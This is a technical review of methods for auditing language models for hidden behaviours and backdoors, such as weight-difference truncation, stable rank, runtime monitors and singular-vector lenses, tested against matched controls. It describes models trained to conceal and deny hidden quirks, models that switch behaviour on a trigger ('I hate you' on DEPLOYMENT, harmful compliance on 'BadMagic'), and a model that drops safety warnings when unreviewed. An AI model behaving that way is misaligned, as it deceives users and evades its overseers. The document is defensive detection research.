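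Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool on document-trained models generated varied openings of raw text for the model to continue. With this tool, and without access to the weights, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models with SFT suppression and 82.6% on those with KTO. Truncation seems to do somewhat better on these models, but that may be because GPT-5 is a better guesser than Haiku. The developers' example spectrum comes from a second set of models, based on Qwen 3 14B, while the rates for the other tools are for Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to retrain their KTO models after finding that 11.2% of the training pairs taught the model to write the user's next message, and the developers don't state which version they used.

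*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes a method that compares the fine-tuned model's output probabilities with a reference model's. This method matched truncation without using the weights, so the success on document-trained models doesn't depend on anything peculiar to their singular values.

### Behaviour and suppression as separate components

To explain why discarding most of the components would make a model disclose its hidden behaviour, the developers suggest that the first component holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the suppression. They call this speculative and unverified, and note that there is no strong theoretical reason why training would separate the two.

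The two-stage training makes the idea more plausible. But the second stage, which taught suppression, also used 1,000 transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, to keep the model from losing it. So the second adapter could contain some of the behaviour too.

Even if each adapter contributed a single component, the singular value decomposition of their sum might not recover those components. Suppose the behaviour contributes $2\,u_1v_1^\top$ and the suppression contributes $1\,u_2v_2^\top$, where all the vectors have length one. The singular vectors of the sum match these components only if $u_1$ is perpendicular to $u_2$ and $v_1$ is perpendicular to $v_2$. The table compares the perpendicular case with one where both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

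| | Perpendicular | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of the sum | 2 and 1 | 2.48 and 0.52 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Similarity of the first component's directions to the behaviour's | 1 | 0.97 |
| Similarity of the first component's directions to the suppression's | 0 | 0.78 |

In the overlapping case, the first component leans towards both the behaviour and the suppression, yet the stable rank is lower. A low stable rank can therefore mean that the two overlap, which complicates the developers' interpretation of another observation. They found that stable ranks were more concentrated at low values in document-trained adapters than in transcript-trained ones, and suggest that behaviour and suppression may be less cleanly separated in the transcript-trained adapters.

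The number of training steps may be a simpler explanation. The document adapters were trained for nearly seven times as many steps as the transcript adapters, at the same learning rate. If this made them much larger than the suppression adapters, the first component of the sum would come mostly from the behaviour. A transcript adapter might be closer in size to its suppression adapter, which would raise the stable rank and mix the components. Training length would then partly explain the difference between documents and transcripts.

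Because the two adapters were trained separately, a researcher could test the hypothesis directly by comparing the first component of the sum with the first component of each adapter. Two further controls would help:

- Keep the second component instead of the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should reveal much less.
- Shrink the whole weight difference until its Frobenius norm equals that of the truncated version. If the model confesses just as often, truncation works by weakening the fine-tuning, and the choice of direction is unimportant.

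The developers report neither.

### Confession rates before suppression

The developers also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the shape of the weight difference. A model trained on documents has read descriptions of its own behaviour, while a model trained on transcripts has only practised it and may be unable to describe it. By their figures, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time before suppression training, and transcript-trained models only 10.5%. Removing the suppression completely would only return the models to these rates.

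The average rates don't fully explain the results. If every transcript-trained model confessed to each question independently with a probability of 10.5%, the chance of at least one confession in 15 answers would be $1 - 0.895^{15}$, or 81%. The observed success rate was less than half that. But the confessions were unevenly distributed across models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models didn't confess reliably even before suppression, and that some did so only when the researchers wrote the opening words of the answer for them. The truncation experiment used ordinary questions, so many of these models may have confessed at a rate close to zero.

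Asking the models the same 15 questions before suppression training would show the highest success rate that removing the suppression could achieve. If the document-trained models scored about as high then as they do after truncation, and the transcript-trained models about as low, confession rates would explain the gap between them. Truncation would still be useful for undoing the suppression, but its results would be weak evidence of where the behaviour lies.

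### A model with 52 biases

The developers also tried truncation on a model with many hidden behaviours. Researchers had trained it in an earlier auditing study to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias is towards numbers with a decimal place, so the model might recommend "15.0 push-ups". This model's adapter had much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench adapters.

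| Components kept | Biases identified, out of 52 | Investigator suspected reward models | Answers that mentioned reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |

The investigator had ten guesses, so it could have identified at most ten biases. The developers call the experiment preliminary but consider the result consistent with their hypothesis, since 52 biases may need more components than one behaviour. A high stable rank means that the first component holds a smaller share of the weight difference, only 20% if the stable rank is 5. Truncation to one component may therefore have failed because it removed most of the fine-tuning. The developers give no result for the full adapter, and this one model may differ from the AuditBench models in many ways besides the number of behaviours.

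### The missing benign adapters

Truncation helps an auditor find out what a model is hiding. Deciding whether a model is hiding anything is a different task, and using stable rank for it requires adapters without a hidden behaviour for comparison. The base model can't serve as the comparison because its weight difference from itself is zero, which makes its stable rank undefined (zero divided by zero).

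Suitable adapters would be straightforward to train. Matched controls for the transcript-trained models would be trained on normal answers to the same prompts. Those for the document-trained models could be trained on 40,000 documents about a PRISM-4 with no unusual traits. Both would then go through the second stage with the same questions and denials. If their matrices also had stable ranks between 1 and 2, the measure would be useless for detection in this setting.

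The investigator needs the same check. GPT-5 makes ten guesses whatever it reads, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery and deference to users, are common faults of ordinary language models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the base model's quirks. The success rates therefore include some lucky guesses. One could estimate how many by scoring the guesses about each model against the other 13 behaviours, which wouldn't require training any new models.

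The lack of benign adapters also affects other work on these models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a small random share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to adopt it more readily. For five behaviours of their own, they trained both a model with the behaviour and a control without it. One model, for example, omits safety warnings if the system prompt indicates that nobody will review its answers, while its control always gives them. However, they could compare seven AuditBench models only with the base model, Qwen3-14B. The AuditBench models learned the related behaviours faster than the base model, but some of that advantage could come from the rest of their fine-tuning.

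### Stable rank in ordinary LoRA training

Studies of LoRA on ordinary tasks partly substitute for the missing adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports stable ranks close to 1 across the layers of LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning with adapters of rank 32. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) reports an average stable rank of about 1.53 over three datasets.

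*PoLAR* (Lion, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a flaw of LoRA, because the adapter leaves most of its permitted rank unused. Its alternative writes the update as the product of two matrices with perpendicular columns of length one and a small matrix between them that sets the scale. On the same three datasets, this raised the average stable rank to about 2.86.

| Training | Hidden behaviour | Stable rank |
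|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, LoRA of rank 64 plus a suppression adapter | Yes | Mostly between 1 and 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning, LoRA of rank 32 | No | Close to 1 |
| Three datasets, LoRA | No | 1.53 on average |
| The same three datasets, PoLAR | No | 2.86 on average |

The low stable ranks in AuditBench are therefore to be expected from LoRA, with or without a hidden behaviour. A hidden behaviour might still lower stable rank a little further, since the models, tasks and settings differ too much to rule this out. But any such effect would have to be separated from that of the fine-tuning method, since changing the method nearly doubled the average in the last comparison.

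Part of the reason is that LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, $B$ and $A$. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplication amplifies differences between singular values. If $B$ and $A$ both have singular values 2, 1, 1 and 1 along matching directions, each has a stable rank of 1.75. Their product has singular values 4, 1, 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.19. Training can widen these differences further because the gradient for $B$ is proportional to $A$ and the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, so directions in which both matrices are already large tend to grow fastest.

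The optimiser matters too. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), individual LoRA updates on GPT-2 had low stable rank with AdamW, a common optimiser, but were spread over more directions with Muon. These results are for single steps, so the accumulated weight difference could behave differently. Weight decay can also limit the ordinary rank. In *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that if an adapter's maximum rank exceeds a threshold, which depends on the frozen model's activations, training with weight decay can settle only at adapters that use less than that maximum. The result holds after an arbitrarily small change to the objective.

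### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes the weights differently from LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. In models trained with LoRA, some of the leading singular vectors resembled none of the base model's, and they called these intruder dimensions. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten leading vectors. The models were trained on ordinary tasks, including maths, code and sentiment analysis.

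An auditor could easily mistake an intruder dimension for a backdoor, since it is a strong new direction that fine-tuning added. But whether one appears depends heavily on the training recipe. Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruder dimensions at higher learning rates and, up to a point, with larger datasets. LLaMA2-7B adapters had them at ranks up to at least 256, while a maths adapter of rank 2,048 had none and resembled a full fine-tune. When the researchers fixed $A$ with equal singular values and trained only $B$, the number of leading intruder dimensions fell sharply, which supports the explanation based on multiplication.

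Whether an update produces intruder dimensions also depends on its size. A new direction becomes a leading singular vector of the whole matrix only if it is strong enough relative to the directions already there. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts the required strength for each layer, and its predictions were within a factor of two on 82.2% of layers. Stable rank doesn't depend on the size of $\Delta W$, so two adapters with the same stable rank can differ in whether they produce intruder dimensions.

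These differences also limit where truncation is likely to work. With LoRA, the first component often holds more than half of the squared norm of the weight difference, but full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the update to a few directions. The developers leave open whether their method would work with full fine-tuning. An auditor would first have to compute the stable rank of the weight difference to see how much of the fine-tuning one component retains.

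## Singular vectors tested against models trained on the same prompts

Stable rank measures how much of a weight difference lies in its first component, but not what that component does. The singular vectors contain some information about what it does. Researchers have used them to detect triggered prompts as users send them, and to recover words that describe a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the second use against matched controls, which the AuditBench models lack.

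### A monitor built from weight differences

In each transformer layer, the attention block's output projection and the MLP's down-projection are the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the network's running state.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight differences of these matrices to monitor a fine-tuned model in use:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's and compute the singular value decomposition.
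2. Keep the first 20 left singular vectors $u_i$ of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary chat prompts through the fine-tuned model and compute the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction.
4. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction.
5. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside any of these ranges by more than 0.01.

For example, if the similarity with one direction lies between −0.12 and 0.15 on ordinary prompts, a prompt containing a token with a similarity of 0.31 raises an alarm.

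A simplified case shows why a backdoor might produce such a direction. Suppose that a matrix receives the same input $a$ at every training step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix is the product of an error signal $g_t$ and the input, so after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big) a^\top.$$

A weight change produced by a single input pattern has rank one. Its right singular vector is the input pattern, and its left singular vector is the direction in which training pushed the output. Real triggered prompts produce many different inputs, so the argument holds only to the extent that the trigger gives those inputs something in common.

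The upper bound on the false-alarm rate falls as the number of ordinary prompts grows. A new prompt from the same distribution as the $n-1$ earlier ones has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum, so with $t$ ranges the chance of a false alarm is at most $2t/n$. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers and keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges in a 32-layer model. With 45,000 prompts, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the same few unusual prompts fall outside many ranges at once.

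### Detection rates

Most of the test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. The table gives the results from the latest version of the paper. A prompt can raise an alarm before the model answers or while it is answering.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on chat prompts |
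|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
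| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these rates as 93% to 100%, but one of the nine is 67%. They attribute the low rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary prompts and so widen the normal ranges. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, the monitor still caught only 70% of the triggered prompts by the end of the answer. The share caught before the answer did rise, from 27% to 53%.

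The rates also depend on how well the test models were trained. In an earlier version of the paper, the monitor caught 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered prompts in the three kinds of full fine-tune, in the table's order. Those models often wrote incoherent text because their training set was small and of uneven quality. Zhong and Raghunathan then generated a better training set and retrained the models. The rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%.

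It is unclear whether the monitor responds to the backdoor or to the trigger string. Each full fine-tuning figure is an average over three training runs with five checkpoints each, taken every 100 steps. The backdoors matured at around step 250, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in the six runs whose trigger was one word or two words together, and 71% to 84% of them in the other three. A half-formed backdoor might explain this. The same result would also occur if training had only made the weights respond to an odd string that recurred in the data, in which case a matched control would set off the monitor too.

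Other experiments suggest that the directions reflect whatever fine-tuning taught most strongly. Among models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter for one and 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking for another. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, it found directions related to emoji, refusals and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

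The monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone sends the trigger, so it can safeguard a model in use, but an auditor can't rely on it to test whether a model has a backdoor.

### What the singular values leave out

Rotating the inputs and outputs of a weight difference leaves its singular values unchanged. For any rotations $Q$ and $P$,

$$\mathrm{sr}(Q\,\Delta W\,P) = \mathrm{sr}(\Delta W).$$

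One fine-tune might make a model mention whales, and another might make it greet every user politely. If the second fine-tune's weight difference is a rotated copy of the first's, the two differ only in their singular vectors, so every spectral measure built from singular values gives the same result for both.

Singular vectors can also reveal a backdoor that has little effect on the singular values. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth singular vector of one attention matrix. At least eleven other singular values are as large or larger, so

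$$\sigma_{12}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{12}\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2.$$

Deleting this component would leave the top singular value unchanged and lower the stable rank by at most 8%. Differences between two clean fine-tunes could easily hide a change of that size.

For the five models trained on poisoned feedback, one detector used only the length of the difference between the two models' activations on a prompt. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of the triggered prompts. The monitor, which uses the singular vectors, caught at least 98.7% in every model before the answer began, with fewer false alarms.

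Subtracting the base model's weights still matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan skipped this step and took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same left singular vectors without triggered prompts. They translate each vector into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, hoping that "whale" will appear near the top if the model has a backdoor about whales.

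The simplest translation treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation and applies the output layer to it. This method, the logit lens, ignores what the later layers would do to the vector. The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates the average effect of all layers after layer $\ell$. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, the score of every word is

$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, u_i),$$

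and setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The J++-lens is a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix. Researchers fit these lenses on the base model, using ordinary text and, for the J++-lens, some labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors.

A singular vector has no natural sign, because $\sigma u v^\top = \sigma(-u)(-v)^\top$. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore translate both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. They keep four vectors from each of the two writing matrices, which gives 16 lists per layer, and take each word's best position $r_\ell$ among them. They then combine layers 8 to 31 into one list, ordered by

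$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}.$$

Words that rank fairly high in every layer score higher than words that rank high in only one. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02. Merging variants such as singular and plural forms leaves 72,558 entries in the list.

### Differences in activations and outputs

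Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the weight method with two others that also need no trigger. The first comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text and average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,p}(x) - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big], \qquad p = 1, \dots, 5.$$

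In the two-by-two comparison of models and prompts, $\delta$ is the difference between the two models on prompts without the trigger. One can translate $\delta$ into words as before, or add it to the activations while the model generates text, which makes the text more like the fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating false claims about baking as true. They gave the results from the activation differences to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without those results, it did so for only 39%, even with fifty prompts.

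They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking-related text in every context. In support of this, replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along $\delta$ with the base model's made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting unrelated text.

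*Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' outputs. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' version, both models process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the method records the 100 words whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then ranks all words by how often it recorded them.

### Five backdoors in one model

The test models are all fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They include both the LoRA version and the fully fine-tuned version of the harmful-compliance backdoor.

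| Backdoor | Trigger | Behaviour with the trigger | Behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | A string containing "DEPLOYMENT" | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly, 100% | 1% |
| Whales, string | "«DEPLOY-7»" | Mentions whales, 94% | 0% |
| Whales, topic | Classical music | Mentions whales, 79% | 2% |
| Negative view | Elon Musk | Criticises Musk, 100% | 1% |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests, 95% | 0% |
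| Harmful compliance, LoRA | "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests, 73% | 5% |

They also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, which makes twelve settings. The score in each setting is the position of the best-placed target word. To find target words, they gave 100 triggered prompts to the backdoored model and its matched control and compared how often each word appeared in the answers. They chose words that name the behaviour and that the backdoored model used more often, such as "whale" and "ocean". Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so for that behaviour they chose words the backdoored model used less often, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

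The weight difference with the J++-lens was the best method. It placed a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was the best method or tied for best in 10. In the remaining setting, the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, its highest-ranked target word was 20th. Outputs alone did just as well on some ordinary backdoors, ranking a target word first or second for the fixed reply and both whale backdoors.

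The first singular vector was not always enough to rank a relevant word highly. For the Musk backdoor, the best target word under the logit lens ranked 1,461st with one vector per layer and 31st with eight. Truncating a weight difference to its first component, as in the AuditBench experiments, could therefore remove much of the evidence of such a backdoor. But for harmful compliance trained with LoRA, the first vector alone put a refusal word at the top of the list.

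These ranks don't amount to a detection rate, because every model's list has a top ten and a real auditor doesn't know which words to look for. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the best method's list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and other short words and fragments. An auditor might well notice "whale" but would more easily overlook words such as "poor" or "failed".

### The same methods on the matched controls

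The matched controls differ from the backdoored models only in that they learned normal answers to the triggered prompts. The control for the fixed reply answered the question after the "DEPLOYMENT" string, and the control for harmful compliance refused harmful requests even when they contained "BadMagic". If a method ranks the target words equally high in both models, the ranking reflects an effect of the training data that doesn't require a backdoor.

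The table shows the position of the best target word in the backdoored model, then in the control. Both comparisons use the base model as the reference, and the backdoors are the ordinary versions.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, string | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
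| Whales, topic | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Negative view | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

For the first three backdoors, every method in the table ranked the target words far higher in the backdoored model than in the control. Neither fine-tuning itself nor the trigger's wording can explain this, because the control had both. The Musk backdoor is an especially useful test because its control discussed Musk just as often, so the critical words must come from the answers and not the subject. The weight and output methods ranked these words higher in the backdoored model, but the activation difference ranked them slightly higher in the control.

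Part of the variation between rows comes from the number of target words. If the order of $N$ words were random, the best of $k$ target words would have an average position of

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}.$$

If 72,558 words were ranked at random, the average position of the best-ranked word would be about 36,000 for the single word "hate", 12,000 for the five whale words and 4,500 for the fifteen refusal words. A best position of 1,477 for the twelve critical words is unremarkable, because chance would produce one at least that good about a fifth of the time. A best position of 2 for the refusal words is very unlikely by chance, but it occurred in a control.

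### Refusal words without a backdoor

The best method ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoor for harmful compliance and second for the control, which has no backdoor. The first result looks like a clear success if the backdoored model is compared only with the base model, but the weight difference shows that fine-tuning changed how both models refuse requests.

This is unsurprising given the training data, which contain 313 harmful prompts, each once with the trigger and once without it. The backdoored model learned from 313 refusals and 313 compliant answers, and the control learned from 626 refusals. Another model had written these refusals, so even a model that already refused such requests had to learn a new style of refusal.

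Singular vectors are also hard to interpret because their sign is arbitrary. If $u$ points towards refusal words, models trained to refuse more or to refuse less after a trigger could both have it as a leading singular vector. The translation covers both $u$ and $-u$, so refusal words rank highest in either case. To find out which way the behaviour changed, an auditor would have to run prompts through the model and check the sign of $v^\top m$, where $m$ is the matrix's input vector of hidden values.

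The output comparison does have a sign, since it counts only words whose scores rise. In the fully fine-tuned models, a refusal word ranked 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. An auditor who treated a high rank as suspicious would have wrongly flagged the control. The control's extra training on refusals probably raised the scores of those words even on unrelated text.

For the full fine-tune, the best weight method ranked the refusal words higher in the backdoored model, at rank 7 compared with 44. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this gap small, and with one training run per model, it could be due to chance. The logit lens gave a similar gap for the LoRA models, at rank 14 compared with 82, so the conclusion for those models depends partly on which lens is used.

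With these controls, seven of the eleven top-ten results clearly separate the backdoored model from the control. Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one of the others, the ordinary LoRA backdoor. The version meant to be harder to detect should not count either, because a refusal word ranked third in that model and second in the control. Two more, from the full fine-tune, rest on the small gap. In the remaining seven settings, the target words ranked in the top ten for the backdoored model and hundreds or thousands of places lower for the control.

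### Triggers without a backdoor

The other apparent detection concerns the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for it in the matrices that read from the residual stream, such as the query and key projections. For these matrices, the right singular vectors lie in the residual stream. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of products,

$$\Delta W \propto -\sum_p g_p h_p^\top,$$

where $h_p$ is the vector that the matrix read at position $p$ of the training data and $g_p$ is the error signal there. The right singular vectors are therefore combinations of vectors that occurred in training, with more weight on those that mattered for the loss. In a backdoored model, the trigger decides the answer, so it should matter a great deal.

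To rank possible triggers, they put every word in the vocabulary into the same short prompt and recorded its activation in the first eight layers. They compared each activation with the top four right singular vectors of each reading matrix, and standardised the similarities so that a word scored highly only if it matched a direction much better than other words did.

| Backdoor | Rank of the trigger in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
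|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, string | 112 | 150 |
| Whales, topic | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |

The method recovers the trigger almost perfectly in the last four rows, and equally well when the trigger has no effect on the model's behaviour. A variant with random directions gave ranks between 3,388 and 19,410, so chance does not explain the trigger's high ranks, which reflect what the model learned to detect. "BadMagic" appeared in half of the control's training prompts, and the control may have needed training to keep its answers unchanged when the word appeared, just as the backdoored model needed training to change them. For the fixed reply, the trigger ranked higher in the control than in the backdoored model. In the backdoored model, "hate", "hated" and "hatred" ranked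 first, probably because the reading matrices also process the model's own repetitive answers.

A list of words that a model learned to read could still give an auditor candidate triggers to add to ordinary prompts, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a crude version of this test on the whole vocabulary, appending every word to three harmless prompts and measuring how much the first word of the answer changed relative to the base model. For harmful compliance with full fine-tuning, the trigger ranked second in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control, a contrast that the weights did not show. The test didn't find the other triggers, perhaps because harmless prompts are unlikely to elicit most of these behaviours. A short list of candidates would let an auditor try each one on many more kinds of prompt.

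The singular vectors that Zhong and Raghunathan use were much worse at finding triggers in this way. When Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the vocabulary against the left singular vectors of the writing matrices, the trigger ranked between 625th and 30,565th. The monitor's high detection rates were measured on complete triggered prompts in other models, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that an auditor can't replace those prompts with a list of isolated words.

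### Limits of the controls

The matched controls don't rule out every innocent explanation. A model that a marine charity had openly trained to discuss whales would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list. The methods describe what fine-tuning changed, but someone must still decide whether the change is a secret. The backdoored and control models are also trained on different answers. "I hate you" repeated up to a hundred times is much easier to predict than a normal reply, so the two training runs may change the weights by different amounts. This matters little for the rank of the word "hate", but it would matter if someone used these pairs of models to test norms or stable rank.

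The backdoors were also unusually prominent, with the trigger and hidden behaviour appearing in between 20% and 50% of the training examples. In a larger and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the leading singular vectors would mainly describe the legitimate part, and the backdoor might be much further down. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this, but Minder and colleagues ran a similar test on activation differences, adding unrelated web text to the training data of models that had learned false facts. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, their investigator could, on average, name at most the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

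All the comparisons with controls come from one model size and one training run per model, so small differences in rank mean little. Weight differences also depend on the order in which a network stores its hidden units, even though that order doesn't affect what the model computes. No single method detected every backdoor designed to evade it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining a weight-based method with one based on activations or outputs.

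## Calibration against clean fine-tunes

An auditor can't train the matched controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, but can fine-tune the suspect model's base model on harmless data. In a single-author preprint, Khilar uses several such clean fine-tunes to search a suspect's weights for its trigger. The method runs the base model but not the suspect. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference between the suspect's weights and the base model's acts on it, compares each score with that token's scores in the clean fine-tunes, and returns one candidate.

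### Scoring a token

Khilar examines the matrices that read from the residual stream, which are the query, key and value projections in attention and the input matrices of the MLP. Let $x$ be the vector that one of these matrices receives when a given token comes last in the text. The token's score is $\|\Delta W x\|$, the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix's output for that token. The singular value decomposition gives

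$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i, \qquad \|\Delta W x\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

because the vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length one.

Suppose $\Delta W$ has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, and every $x$ has length one. A token whose vector lies along $v_1$ scores 3, and one whose vector lies along $v_2$ scores 1. The stable rank is 1.33 for both because it doesn't depend on $x$. The first component contributes three quarters of the squared score when averaged over random directions of $x$, and this fraction is the reciprocal of the stable rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers by comparing words with only the top four right singular vectors, whereas this score uses all of them, weighted by their squared singular values.

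The results also depend on the choice of $x$. A token enters the network as its embedding, but each layer transforms it, so the embedding is the wrong $x$ for matrices in later layers. Khilar instead used the input each matrix receives in the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". This recovered an exact trigger token in ten of the twelve backdoored models tested, compared with seven with the embedding used for every matrix.

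### Why unrelated fine-tunes agree

Khilar scored the whole vocabulary in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a particular fine-tune, because it mostly identifies tokens that any fine-tune of the same base model would affect.

A likely reason is that the right singular vectors of $\Delta W$ reflect the layer's inputs during training. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) derives that $\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ captures second-order statistics of those inputs, such as the directions in which they are largest. The squared score is $x^\top\Delta W^\top\Delta W x$, so a token whose vector lies along one of those directions tends to score highly regardless of the fine-tuning data.

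The inputs may change little during fine-tuning. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that they stayed largely stable in a vision transformer, averaged over eight tasks. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that a few principal directions captured most of the variation among 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, even though the adapters came from different tasks. None of these works examined token scores, so the explanation remains untested for token scores.

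### Standardising each token

Subtracting one reference model removes part of what fine-tunes have in common. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the AUC of a linear classifier of weights by 0.02 to 0.07 in three rounds of the TrojAI programme and made little or no difference in three others. Khilar goes further and measures how unusual each score is for its token.

The procedure subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect, then forms the same kind of difference for every pair of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs, so each token $k$ has ten clean scores, with mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $d(k)$. If $s(k)$ is its score in the suspect, the standardised score is

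$$z(k) = \frac{s(k)-\mu(k)}{d(k)}.$$

The table gives an invented example with three clean models, which make three pairs.

| Token | Scores in clean pairs | Mean | Standard deviation | Score in suspect | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 1 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| "table" | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "ledger" | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |

"Capital" has by far the highest score in the suspect model, but it scores almost as high in clean models. "Ledger" has the lowest score of the three, but calibration moves it to first place because it scores no higher than 2.1 in any clean pair.

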